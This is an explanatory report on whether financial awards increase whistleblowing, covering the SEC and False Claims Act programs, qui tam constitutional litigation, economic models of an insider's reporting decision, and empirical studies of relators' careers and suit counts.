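# Do Financial Rewards Increase Whistleblowing? Evidence from the SEC and False Claims Act Programs

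## How the SEC and False Claims Act reward programs work

Whistleblower reward programs pay people who report wrongdoing a percentage of the money the government collects as a result. This payment is called an award or, informally, a bounty. The United States federal government has two of the best-known programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, pays for information about violations of securities law. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government, lets a private person sue the wrongdoer on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Such a case is called a qui tam suit, and the person who files it is called the relator.

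Both programs respond to the same problem. The people best placed to see a fraud are usually insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who learned of it through their work, and they can lose their livelihood by reporting it. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *The False Claims Reform Act of 1985* (1986) that fraud is usually very hard to detect without help from people close to it or involved in it. The committee cited a 1983 survey of about 5,000 federal employees, in which 69% of those who believed they had direct knowledge of illegal conduct had not reported it. Of those who had not reported it, 53% said nothing would have come of a report, and 37% said they feared reprisal.

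That survey covered civil servants, but the committee also heard from employees of private contractors. Robert Wityczak, who had exposed false time charges at the defense company Rockwell International, testified that his superiors limited his access to documents, made him sweep floors and clean a 50-gallon coffee pot, and eventually fired him. John Gravitt, who worked at a General Electric plant in Ohio, said that news of a coming government audit spread quickly through the plant, so everyone was on good behavior when the auditors arrived. If he was right, more audits would not have made up for employees staying silent.

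### From the 1863 Act to Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the Union Army. A wrongdoer owed double the government's loss plus $2,000 for each false claim. A relator, the private person who sued on the government's behalf, kept half if the suit succeeded but paid the whole cost of bringing it. The Act gave the government no power to take over the case.

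In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the government objected that the relator had based his suit on a criminal indictment and brought no information of his own. The Supreme Court let the suit stand because the statute did not require original information. The Attorney General then asked Congress to abolish qui tam suits. The House agreed, but the Senate did not. Their compromise of December 1943 kept the suits but capped the relator's share at 10% if the government took over the case and 25% if it did not. It also barred suits that relied on information the government already had. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, courts read this bar so strictly that it blocked suits by people who had given the government the information themselves. In 1984, a federal appeals court rejected Wisconsin's suit over a Medicaid fraud that the state had investigated on its own, because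 the state had reported its findings to the federal government, as federal law required.

Congress overhauled the False Claims Act on 27 October 1986. The amendments raised damages from double to triple the government's loss, guaranteed relators a minimum share of the recovery where the 1943 law had set only maximums, and added remedies for employees who suffer retaliation.

The SEC gained the power to pay whistleblowers much later, in 1988, and only for reports of insider trading. According to Fons's *Whistleblower Provisions*, few people applied and even fewer received anything. The Dodd-Frank Act of 21 July 2010, the main financial reform law to follow the 2008 crisis, replaced that program with one covering securities violations in general. The SEC issued the rules for it in 2011.

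### An SEC tip, from report to payment

A tip is a report sent to the SEC, whether or not its sender later claims an award. Anyone can send one, but only some tips can earn money, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions. The person must provide the information voluntarily, meaning before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the same subject. It must also be original, so it has to come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the person must submit it to the SEC itself. Dodd-Frank allows anonymous tips if the tipster acts through a lawyer and reveals their identity to the SEC before any payment.

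The SEC's enforcement staff then decide what to do with the tip. Some tips start an investigation. In fiscal 2025, the agency awarded about $2 million to a person whose information led it to open an inquiry into an ongoing fraud. Other tips help an existing investigation. That same year, a group of tipsters shared about $12 million for leads that widened a case and for meeting with the staff many times. A tipster gets no award if the staff never receive the information or don't use it, however accurate it was.

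A tipster can receive an award only if the investigation ends in a covered action, an SEC enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. Sanctions are the money that the SEC or a court orders the wrongdoer to pay. The SEC posts a notice of each covered action on its website, and tipsters have 90 calendar days from the posting to apply, according to its program page. The staff review the applications and issue a preliminary determination recommending an award or a denial. Applicants can ask to see the record and request reconsideration before the Commission issues a final order.

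The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Dodd-Frank created and which the SEC funds entirely with sanctions paid by violators. Payment can come long after the final order. In fiscal 2025 the fund paid out $170 million, although the Commission had granted only a little over $60 million in new awards, because it was working through a backlog of sums it already owed. Awards are a share of the money collected, so some successful applicants initially receive nothing. The Commission granted an award to one person who had named witnesses and documents, explained complex transactions between many entities and helped the staff prepare subpoenas, but it had collected nothing from the wrongdoer by the date of the final order.

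SEC awards in a case must total between 10% and 30% of the sanctions collected, and all the tipsters who helped with the case share that total. Within that range, the SEC pays more for information that mattered a great deal to the case, and it describes the information's importance as a critical driver of the percentage. It also pays more for sustained help during the investigation or litigation, for reports of violations that are still harming investors or that took place partly abroad, and for use of the employer's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who waited unreasonably long to report, who took part in the misconduct or profited from it, or who interfered with the internal reporting system.

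A rule in force since December 2020 makes most of this weighing unnecessary in smaller cases. If the Commission does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million, and none of the factors that lower an award is present, it presumes that the tipster should get the full 30%. The presumption therefore covers cases in which the SEC expects to collect up to about $16.7 million. The Commission can still depart from it if the tipster gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. The presumption does not apply to larger cases, but the Commission may not lower the percentage merely because the award would be large. Its largest award so far, in May 2023, was $279 million.

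### A qui tam suit, from complaint to recovery

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a relator starts by filing a complaint in court in the government's name. The complaint is sealed, so neither the public nor the defendant knows of it. The relator also gives the government a copy and a written account of substantially all the important evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good cause. Congress added the seal requirement in 1986 after the Justice Department warned that open complaints might alert the targets of criminal investigations.

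Under the first-to-file rule, once someone files a suit, no other private person can bring one based on the same underlying facts while the case is pending. The court must also dismiss a suit if the substance of its allegations has already appeared in the press or in certain federal proceedings and reports, unless the government objects or the relator is an original source of the information. This second rule replaced the 1943 bar and is more lenient toward the kind of relator whom earlier courts had turned away.

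While the complaint is sealed, the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the case. If it intervenes, the relator remains a party but cannot veto a settlement that the court finds fair. If it declines, the relator may continue the case alone, at their own expense unless they win.

Even when a relator pursues a suit alone, the government can step in later for good cause and ask the court to end it. In a recent example, Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 as a regional director at Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She told the Food and Drug Administration about what she saw as breaches of the trial's rules, and Ventavia fired her the same day. The Justice Department declined to take over her qui tam suit but later intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public-health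 policy and would burden federal agencies with heavy discovery and oversight. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal. Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, wrote for the court that the claims "remain the Government's to control." The court also rejected her separate retaliation claim.

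A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim. The penalty ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 per claim in mid-2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026). If a supplier overcharged Medicare by $6 million through 100 false invoices, it would owe $18 million in damages and between $1.4 million and $2.9 million in penalties, or about $20 million in total. Most cases settle for less than the statute allows.

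If the government takes over the case, the relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds, depending on how much the relator contributed; otherwise the share is 25% to 30%. The defendant also pays a winning relator's legal fees and reasonable expenses. A court can reduce the share below these ranges if the relator planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted for a role in it gets nothing. If the government takes over a case based mainly on information already public, the relator can receive at most 10%.

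In fiscal 2025, relators' awards looked much smaller than these percentages suggest. They totaled $330 million, just over 6% of the money that the government attributed to qui tam suits, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries Over $6.8 Billion* (2026). The most likely explanation is timing, because a relator cannot collect a share of money that the defendant has not yet paid. The year's total included more than $2.8 billion in judgments still on appeal, according to another firm, Covington, in *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If all of those judgments came from qui tam suits, the awards were around 13% of the remaining qui tam money, which is close to the bottom of the normal range.

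### The same $20 million under each program

The two sets of percentages overlap, and a recovery of $20 million shows by how much.

| Route | Share of the sum collected | Award on $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| SEC tip | 10% to 30% | $2 million to $6 million |
| Qui tam suit with intervention | 15% to 25% | $3 million to $5 million |
| Qui tam suit without intervention | 25% to 30% | $5 million to $6 million |

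The SEC tipster's possible award varies the most. Thirty percent of $20 million is $6 million, which exceeds the $5 million limit for the presumption of a maximum award, so the Commission can choose any point in the range. A slightly smaller case might pay more. An eligible tipster could expect the full 30% of $16 million, or $4.8 million, while 20% of $20 million is $4 million. All of these sums assume that the wrongdoer pays in full. If the SEC orders $20 million and collects half of it, the award is between $1 million and $3 million.

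In the invoice example, the government lost $6 million. A relator who wins alone and receives the top share also gets $6 million. Because damages are tripled, the government still keeps about $14 million, more than it lost.

The larger difference between the programs is who controls the case. The SEC decides whether to investigate a tip, whom to charge and on what terms to settle, and the tipster can't force it to act. Under the False Claims Act, a relator files a lawsuit and can pursue it even if the Justice Department declines to take it over. That right may have mattered as much as the money to the 53% in the 1983 survey who kept quiet because they expected nothing to happen.

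A relator has more control over the case than an SEC tipster, but must find lawyers willing to pursue it for years. The complaint normally names the relator, whose identity becomes public when the court lifts the seal. An SEC tipster can stay anonymous to the employer and the public throughout, and does not have to prove anything in court. The SEC can also reward several people in one case, while the first-to-file rule generally leaves a second relator with nothing. The False Claims Act has no equivalent of the SEC's $1 million threshold, but it covers only fraud that costs the federal government money or attempts to do so.

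### Whether qui tam suits are constitutional

The relator's control of the case also makes the False Claims Act vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Article II vests executive power in the President and requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed and to appoint the officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. Defendants argue that a private person who sues in the government's name exercises executive power without meeting any of these terms. The argument does not apply to the SEC's program because an SEC tipster does not represent the government in court.

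The objection gained force in 2023, when Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a dissent that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits under Article II. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Supreme Court should consider the question in a suitable case. In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed a qui tam suit as unconstitutional. The relator, a doctor named Clarissa Zafirov, had accused her employer and related companies in 2019 of submitting false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, and the Justice Department had declined to take over the case. Judge Mizelle held that Dr. Zafirov could not bring the suit because a relator is an officer of the United States and no President had appointed her.

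On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, disagreed. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must both hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority. Judge Branch (2026), writing for the court in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, concluded that relators do not meet the first condition because their role lasts for one case, their pay is a single sum that depends on winning, and nobody else can take over the role if they give up. She compared them to a surgeon in an 1879 case who examined pension applicants only when they turned up and received a fee for each examination. The Supreme Court did not consider him an officer.

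The defendants' best counterexample was the independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed for a single investigation, whom the Supreme Court had treated as an officer in 1988. Branch answered that an independent counsel was paid by the government and that a successor could take over the investigation midway, as had happened in the 1988 case.

Because the first condition settled the matter, the court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. It also sent back to Judge Mizelle the arguments about executive power and faithful execution, which do not depend on whether a relator is an officer. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier courts rejected the faithful execution argument because they thought the government kept enough control over qui tam suits. The Jackson ruling supports that view because the government ended a suit it had earlier declined to join.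 But the government cannot stop a relator from filing, so a court that cares most about who starts a prosecution could still side with the defendants.

Two other appeals courts are considering whether qui tam suits are constitutional. In the Fifth Circuit, a medical practice that lost a jury trial over Medicare billing is challenging the statute in *United States ex rel. Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*. The full court upheld qui tam suits in 2001, but two of its current judges have called for it to reconsider the issue, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Justice Department has joined the case to defend the law. In the Third Circuit, the drugmaker Janssen is appealing a $1.64 billion judgment in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products*. The judges heard argument in March 2026 and then appointed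 a mediator, and the case was still pending in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). A settlement would end that case without a ruling on the constitutional question.

In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review a qui tam case against Eli Lilly that would have let it take up the issue. In Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges*, attorneys at the firm Sheppard expected a petition in Zafirov to follow, but none had come to light by early December.

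## What an insider gains and loses by reporting

An insider who discovers a fraud has to weigh an uncertain award, usually years away, against costs that can begin the next day. One way to write the decision is as an inequality. A person reports if

d·p·s·S + M > C + L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Discount for waiting: the value today of a dollar that arrives when the case ends |
| p | Chance that the case succeeds and the government collects money |
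| s | Award share |
| S | Sanction collected |
| M | Moral value of reporting: the most the person would give up to see the wrong reported |
| C | Career and retaliation cost |
| L | Loss on the person's stock or options in the company |

The product of the first four terms is the expected award in today's money. In the earlier example of a supplier that sent Medicare false invoices, S was $20 million. Suppose the relator would receive 20% of that, has a one-in-four chance of winning and would wait four years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, d is about 0.89, and the expected award is 0.89 × 0.25 × $4 million, or roughly $890,000. An insider who stands to lose less than that would gain on average by reporting, even with no moral interest in the matter.

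The insider's decision depends on what they believe about each term. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often do not know about regulators' whistleblower programs or doubt that the regulator will investigate. Those doubts lower p, and fear of the consequences raises C. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, nondisclosure agreements are common in many industries, and potential whistleblowers may not understand that federal law protects reports to federal authorities.

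M is the hardest term to measure. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 relators who had won money in cases against drug companies, and all 26 said the award had not been their motive. People may not describe their own motives accurately, so experiments offer a better test. L is zero for anyone without company stock, which is probably most workers in the studies. However, one of the 26 said she would have been worth a lot more if she had stayed and taken stock options.

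### What happened to relators at work

The largest body of evidence on what insiders lose by reporting comes from Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They collected 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012 and obtained court documents for 1,926 of them. The documents covered 897 employees who had raised the problem inside the company before going to court. Of these, 505 (56%) wrote that the company had fired them, 219 (24%) that it had harassed them and 82 (9%) that it had demoted them. Another 275 (31%) described no retaliation. Dey and colleagues give a lower figure for firing, 37%, because they divide by the 1,355 entries in their table instead of the 897 people, and many people described more than one kind of retaliation.

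A complaint is one side's account of a dispute. People may also be more likely to sue after losing their job, since they no longer have it to protect, so the firing rate among all insiders who speak up is probably lower than 56%.

Their later careers look better. Dey and colleagues found profiles on a professional networking site for 89 relators who had worked at public companies. On average, they started their next job after a gap of 1.1 years. That job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. The most recent job, which began an average of eight years after the suit, was at least as good for 58%. By then 42% had changed industry, though some would have done so anyway. Only six of the 89 had been senior executives, and none of the six went straight to an equal or better job. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public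 profile, which would make these figures too favorable.

Dey and colleagues used background checks, which record where people live but not what they earn, so they took the median income of each person's census tract, a small neighborhood unit, as a stand-in for the person's own income. They then paired 86 of the relators with coworkers of similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company, and compared how the two groups' neighborhood incomes changed after the suit, a method called difference-in-differences. Relative to their coworkers, relators' neighborhood income was 7.3% lower in the year after filing and 8.6% lower (about $6,500 a year) over ten years.

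In a larger group of 1,168 relators, whom the researchers did not match with colleagues, average neighborhood income barely changed, from about $74,400 in the ten years before the suit to $76,200 in the ten years after. The loss may therefore come mostly from relators not moving to better neighborhoods when they otherwise would have. Neighborhood income also misses a large pay cut if the person stays in the same house, so the true loss of earnings could be well above $6,500.

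Relators were also more likely to face court judgments or liens (legal claims on a person's property), by 7.7 percentage points in the first year and about 2 points a year over longer periods. Dey and colleagues found no clear rise in bankruptcies and no clear difference in divorces, traffic violations or criminal records. The evidence on divorce is limited because some states do not publish the filings, and only about 2% of people in the larger group had a recorded divorce in the ten years before the suit. Public records also do not reveal depression or anxiety. In the drug company interviews, 13 of the 26 relators described stress-related health problems, and six described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict.

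### Why an earlier study found worse outcomes

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of them, and the researchers could follow what happened to the 17 employees who did not conceal their identity. Of these, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed a fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again." Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees "seem to lose outright" by speaking up.

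The two studies agree more than their conclusions and the misleading 37% figure for firing suggest. In the data of Dey and colleagues, 69% of employees who first complained internally described some form of retaliation. The other study's rate is 82%, but it covers only 17 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 96%, and the gap between the studies could be chance.

The studies disagree about what happened to whistleblowers afterward. Dyck and colleagues relied mainly on accounts from whistleblowers and their lawyers, often given while the damage was recent, whereas Dey and colleagues followed people for up to ten years. Fame probably matters too. Bingham's name was attached to a nationally known scandal, and any future employer could look it up. Most qui tam suits attract far less attention.

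The drug company relators' experiences were closer to the earlier, harsher findings, even though all of them had won. Of the 22 insiders, 18 said the company pressured them, and at least eight described severe financial trouble. Only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. Many had also done much unpaid work for the investigation, such as copying documents and secretly recording colleagues, and one estimated spending thousands of hours on the case. This labor belongs in C, but the study of neighborhood incomes leaves it out.

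### The award against the income loss

A loss of $6,500 a year for 20 years, discounted at 3%, has a present value of about $97,000. Dey and colleagues estimate that the average relator can expect an award of about $140,000, and conclude that the program compensates relators for the income they lose.

The $140,000 figure is the product of three averages: an 18.5% chance of a settlement, a settlement of $3.8 million and an award share of 20%. It is not reduced for lawyers' fees, taxes or the wait, which averaged four years from filing. A losing defendant must pay the relator's reasonable legal fees, but the drug company relators said fees also came out of their awards. Any fee above about 31% would leave the relator with less than the lost income. At 40%, the relator would keep $84,000, which is $13,000 less than that loss.

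The time between jobs adds to the cost. Dey and colleagues put typical pay at a public company at about $50,600, so 1.1 years without work would cost around $56,000 before any unemployment benefits. Adding the long-term loss brings the total to $153,000, which is more than the expected award even if the lawyers took nothing.

However, the $140,000 figure is probably much too low. The $3.8 million appears to be an average across all courts and years, including the many in which no suit settled, so multiplying it by the chance of a settlement counts the failures twice. The study's 5,138 suits produced $18.3 billion in settlements, or about $3.6 million per suit, counting those that produced nothing. A 20% share of that is roughly $710,000, which leaves about $430,000 after a 40% fee. This is nearly three times the combined cost of lower income and a year without work. Relators who file together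 have to divide the award, but on average it still seems to exceed the measured losses.

### Why the average misleads

Few relators receive anything close to the $710,000 average. In the average court and year, more than four suits in five ended without a settlement. The amount also depends heavily on which agency the company defrauded. The 2,874 suits involving the Department of Health and Human Services brought in nearly $15 billion, so a 20% share comes to about $1 million per suit. The 49 suits involving the Environmental Protection Agency brought in $2 million altogether, and the same share comes to about $8,000 per suit.

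Payouts in successful cases also vary widely. The drug company relators received between $100,000 and $42 million after fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. Those cases were among the most lucrative in the program, and the researchers interviewed only people who had won.

Most people would give up some of the average gain to avoid such a gamble. Suppose an insider has $300,000 in savings and values each doubling of wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. An 18.5% chance of $3.85 million, and otherwise nothing, is worth $710,000 on average, but this person would accept about $190,000 for certain instead. If lawyers take 40% of the winnings, the certain amount falls to about $150,000, close to the $153,000 in lost income and wages. These amounts still overstate the reward's value, since the calculation assumes every winner gets the same award and ignores the wait. For an insider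 in this position, the decision would depend largely on M.

Relators also suffer losses before they receive any award. The drug company cases took 4.9 years on average. One relator could not find work, sold two houses, lost his cars to repossession and used up his retirement savings. An award larger than a relator's total losses can still arrive too late to prevent such hardship.

### Lowering the cost of reporting

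The inequality can be rearranged to give the smallest award that would persuade someone to report:

s·S > (C + L − M) / (d·p)

A person who would lose $97,000 by reporting, owns no company stock, places no moral value on reporting and does not mind risk needs an award of about $590,000 if the chance of success is 18.5% and the wait is four years. At a 20% share, the government would have to collect about $3 million, so this person would not report smaller frauds. Because the loss is certain while the award is unlikely and late, reducing C by a dollar encourages reporting as much as adding about six dollars to a winner's award, and more if the person is risk-averse.

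The law already tries to reduce C by prohibiting retaliation. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019), in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, point out that courts often struggle to establish that an employer fired someone for reporting, since the employer can blame poor performance. They regard awards as compensation for damage that courts cannot measure well. They also doubt that confidentiality protects people much. Most whistleblowers complain internally first, and often only a few employees know about the wrongdoing, so the company can usually work out who reported it. This may limit the protection an SEC tipster gets from the legal right to anonymity.

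Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether a lower C brings more reports by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. A reduction in C should matter most in those companies, so a general change in the economy is a less likely explanation for the result. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit.

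Workplace safety complaints do not earn awards, so some people were willing to report for other reasons, but only once the risk to their livelihood fell. Evidence from qui tam suits indicates that larger awards also bring more reports, but the benefits study shows that awards are not the only way to increase reporting. The study is weaker evidence about well-paid insiders, since unemployment benefits replace only part of a salary and would make little difference to someone with a large sum at stake.

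### How large an award should be

An award that persuades one more person to report is not necessarily good policy. Givati (2015), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, modeled an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who can report it for an award. Reporting makes the employee suffer personally, and the employee can also make a false report that sometimes succeeds. In this model, the award is not a loss to society because it only moves money from one party to another, but the employee's suffering and false reports are.

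The best award at first rises with how much an employee would lose by reporting, because a larger award is needed to get employees to come forward and to make employers fear that they will. Beyond some point, the best award drops to zero, and society tolerates the violation because exposing it would do too much harm to the employee who reports it.

The risk of false reports has a similar effect, because obeying the law protects employers less if innocent ones are also likely to be punished. To restore the advantage of obeying, the government has to make true reports more likely, which a larger award does. But once the risk is high enough, the necessary award would attract so many false reports that it is better to offer no award. When the risk is low, awards are a better tool than additional investigators, because investigators cost money however honest the reports are.

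*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017), a later article, applied this approach to the awards programs of the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. One result is that minor violations may need larger awards than serious ones. If a company gains $1 million by breaking the law and the sanction is $10 million, a 10% chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If the sanction is only $2 million, the chance has to be 50%, so more employees must be willing to report. The actual programs pay smaller awards for minor violations, because each award is a percentage of the sanction.

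Givati also argued that awards should be larger for people with more to lose, such as young employees at a start-up, who risk more of their future careers than workers about to retire from a car manufacturer. The factors in the SEC's 2011 rules did not include what the whistleblower stood to lose, the chance that a true report would fail or the violator's gain relative to the sanction. The SEC's criteria have a practical advantage that the model leaves out, because the agency can judge how useful a tip was far more easily than how much its sender suffered.

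Another model, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, also supports larger awards where retaliation is severe, but combines them with tougher penalties for false reports. It implies that awards work only if courts can reliably distinguish true accusations from false ones. In Iwasaki's (2025) model, which also covers reports made inside the company, a moderate award makes internal reporting more likely, but a large enough one eliminates it. The best award balances the violations that internal reports prevent against the deterrence from reports to the government.

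Heyes and Kapur (2008), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, left awards out and asked how often a regulator should pursue tips and how severely it should punish wrongdoers. They found that the answer depends on whether people report to clear their conscience, to benefit society or to punish their employer. In general, the best policy was neither to impose the maximum penalty nor to pursue every tip, even if pursuing tips cost nothing.

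Their distinction also affects how M should enter the inequality. Someone who wants a clear conscience gains M by reporting, whatever the regulator does next, but someone who wants to stop the harm gains it only if the report succeeds. For the second person, the term is closer to p·M. A regulator that ignores most tips would discourage that person even if the awards were large and the employer never retaliated.

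## False Claims Act evidence on the number and quality of reports

Relators filed 31 qui tam suits in fiscal 1987, the first year after Congress strengthened the False Claims Act, and 1,297 in fiscal 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*, the 18,253 suits filed over that period account for $61.0 billion of the $85.7 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act, and relators' awards come to almost $10 billion. Advocates of awards often cite totals like these, which are good evidence that relators' suits bring in a lot of money. But they are poor evidence that awards persuaded anyone to report, because many other things that affect the number of suits changed over the same four decades.

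### Why the number of suits proves little

The normal award percentages have been the same since 1986, but the number of suits has gone up and down.

| Fiscal year | Health care | Defense | Other | Total suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 31 |
| 1997 | 269 | 79 | 200 | 548 |
| 2001 | 181 | 41 | 92 | 314 |
| 2013 | 504 | 78 | 175 | 757 |
| 2021 | 389 | 27 | 182 | 598 |
| 2024 | 370 | 33 | 577 | 980 |
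| 2025 | 458 | 41 | 798 | 1,297 |

The total fell by 43% between 1997 and 2001, although Congress had not cut the awards. It probably depends on how much fraud there is to report, which tends to grow with federal spending, and on the supply of lawyers. Relators cannot represent themselves, so if more firms specialize in these cases, people who previously could not have found a lawyer can sue, even though the award is no larger.

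Some suits may also have replaced cases the government would have brought itself. The Justice Department opened 340 False Claims Act matters of its own in 1987 but only 61 in 2002, when relators filed 319 suits. The total number of new matters barely changed, from 371 to 380. Relators still seem to have added to enforcement, since annual settlements and judgments rose from $86 million to $1.2 billion. But the number of suits probably overstates how many frauds would otherwise have gone unpunished.

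Suits unrelated to health care or defense, the program's traditional fields, made up 221 of the 317 additional suits in fiscal 2025, a record year, or 70%. Relators filed 699 more suits in 2025 than in 2021, and 616 of those were in this "other" category. Nick Mendoza, a whistleblower lawyer, wrote in the TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that such suits drove the increase almost entirely, which is a little too strong for the one-year change but closer to accurate for the longer period. Health care suits were still below their 2013 level.

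Many of the new relators are data miners, companies or individuals who search public records for signs of fraud, rather than insiders. According to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026), data miners have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since fiscal 2024. If their share was 45% in fiscal 2025, everyone else filed about 710 suits, almost the same as the total for fiscal 2023. Pandemic loans were a frequent target because the Small Business Administration had published data about the borrowers. By spring 2026, the department had received more than 780 further suits and expected another record year.

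Data miners respond to money, since their business is earning awards. But they have no job or company stock to lose, so C and L in the earlier inequality are close to zero, and a small expected award is enough for them. Public data and better software have also made suits cheaper to prepare. The growth of data miners shows how outsiders respond when the cost of reporting falls, but it provides very little evidence about whether an award can persuade an employee to risk a career.

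Policy changes also affect the number of suits. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, said that relators filed a record number of suits over evaded customs duties in 2025, over 50% more than the average of the previous five years. Most of these cases concerned goods made in China. Tariffs and the government's interest in enforcing them had both increased, so the number of suits would probably have risen regardless of the award.

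### Three rulings that raised the value of a suit

A better test compares potential relators who face a larger award with others who, at the same time, do not. Dey and colleagues made this comparison across federal circuits. The 94 trial districts are grouped into 12 circuits, and a trial court must follow the rulings of its own circuit's appeals court but not those of the others. When one appeals court interprets the False Claims Act in relators' favor, a suit becomes more valuable only in that circuit. The researchers used three such rulings and their full set of 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012.

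In *Killingsworth v. Northrop* (1994), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the case. Elsewhere, the department could veto a settlement even in a case it had declined to join. The ruling helped relators because a settlement can limit the government's right to bring related claims later. Without a veto, a relator could offer a defendant broader protection from those claims in exchange for a larger payment. The ruling also gave the department a new reason to join cases, to prevent such bargains, and cases it joins are much more likely to settle. Dey and colleagues treated this advantage as ending in 2001, when the Ninth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Mackby* that triple damages could be unconstitutionally excessive.

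*United States v. Larry Reed & Sons* (2002), which applied in the Eighth Circuit, held that damages were not limited to the amount alleged in the original complaint. A whistleblower who discovered during the case that the fraud was larger than expected could therefore claim more, and the award would grow with the amount recovered.

*Tyson v. Amerigroup* (2007) concerned the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A jury had found against a health insurer, which objected that the penalties were excessive. According to Dey and colleagues, the courts allowed penalties far above the damages. The relator's law firm advertised the result as the largest jury award ever under the statutes involved.

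The researchers then made a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose the average district in the Eighth Circuit received ten suits a year before 2002 and 13 afterward, while the average district elsewhere went from ten to 12. Two of the three additional suits would probably have come anyway, so the method attributes only one to the ruling. In the study itself, the equation for the number of suits N in a given district and year is

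ln(1 + N) = a·T + district effect + year effect + error

T equals 1 if a favorable ruling is in force and 0 otherwise, and *a* is the effect of the ruling. The district effect accounts for permanent differences between districts, such as Los Angeles receiving more suits than Alaska. The year effect accounts for changes that affect every district at once, such as growth in Medicare spending.

This approach is credible only if the rulings did not result from local trends in fraud. Appeals courts assign cases to randomly selected panels of three judges, which makes such a link unlikely. Dey and colleagues also found no significant difference in trends between the affected districts and others before the rulings. Settlements grew in the affected districts afterward, as expected if the rulings made suits more valuable.

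### What happened to suits after the rulings

Dey and colleagues estimated each effect in four ways, adding different economic and court data to the equation or changing the method. The table gives their simplest estimate first. The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error is usually considered weak evidence.

| Outcome | Change after a ruling | Standard error | Range of the four estimates |
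|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suits | +6.9% | 3.4 | 5.0% to 10.7% |
| Length of the government's investigation | +36.5% | 8.1 | 29.4% to 39.7% |
| Share of suits with intervention | +3.2 points | 0.4 | 3.0 to 5.2 points |
| Share of suits settled | +3.0 points | 0.7 | 1.9 to 3.1 points |
| Share of suits reported inside the company first | +1.3 points | 1.5 | 0.1 to 1.3 points |

The paper gives the increases in intervention and settlement as "3.2%" and "3%", but its tables show that these are percentage points. The average district had an intervention rate of 18.0% and a settlement rate of 18.5%, so the relative increases are about 18% and 16%. The figure for investigations understates the change because it is an increase of 0.365 in the logarithm, which is equivalent to an increase of 44%.

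The increase in suits is the least certain of the positive results. It is barely twice its standard error, and the main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The highest estimate, 10.7%, is significant at the stricter 5% level. It comes from a method that estimates each ruling's effect separately, using circuits that had none of the three rulings as the comparison group.

The increase is also small in absolute terms. The average district received 2.9 suits a year, so a 6.9% increase is roughly one additional suit per district every four or five years. The rulings were in force for about 257 district-years, which implies only 50 to 70 additional suits in the whole study.

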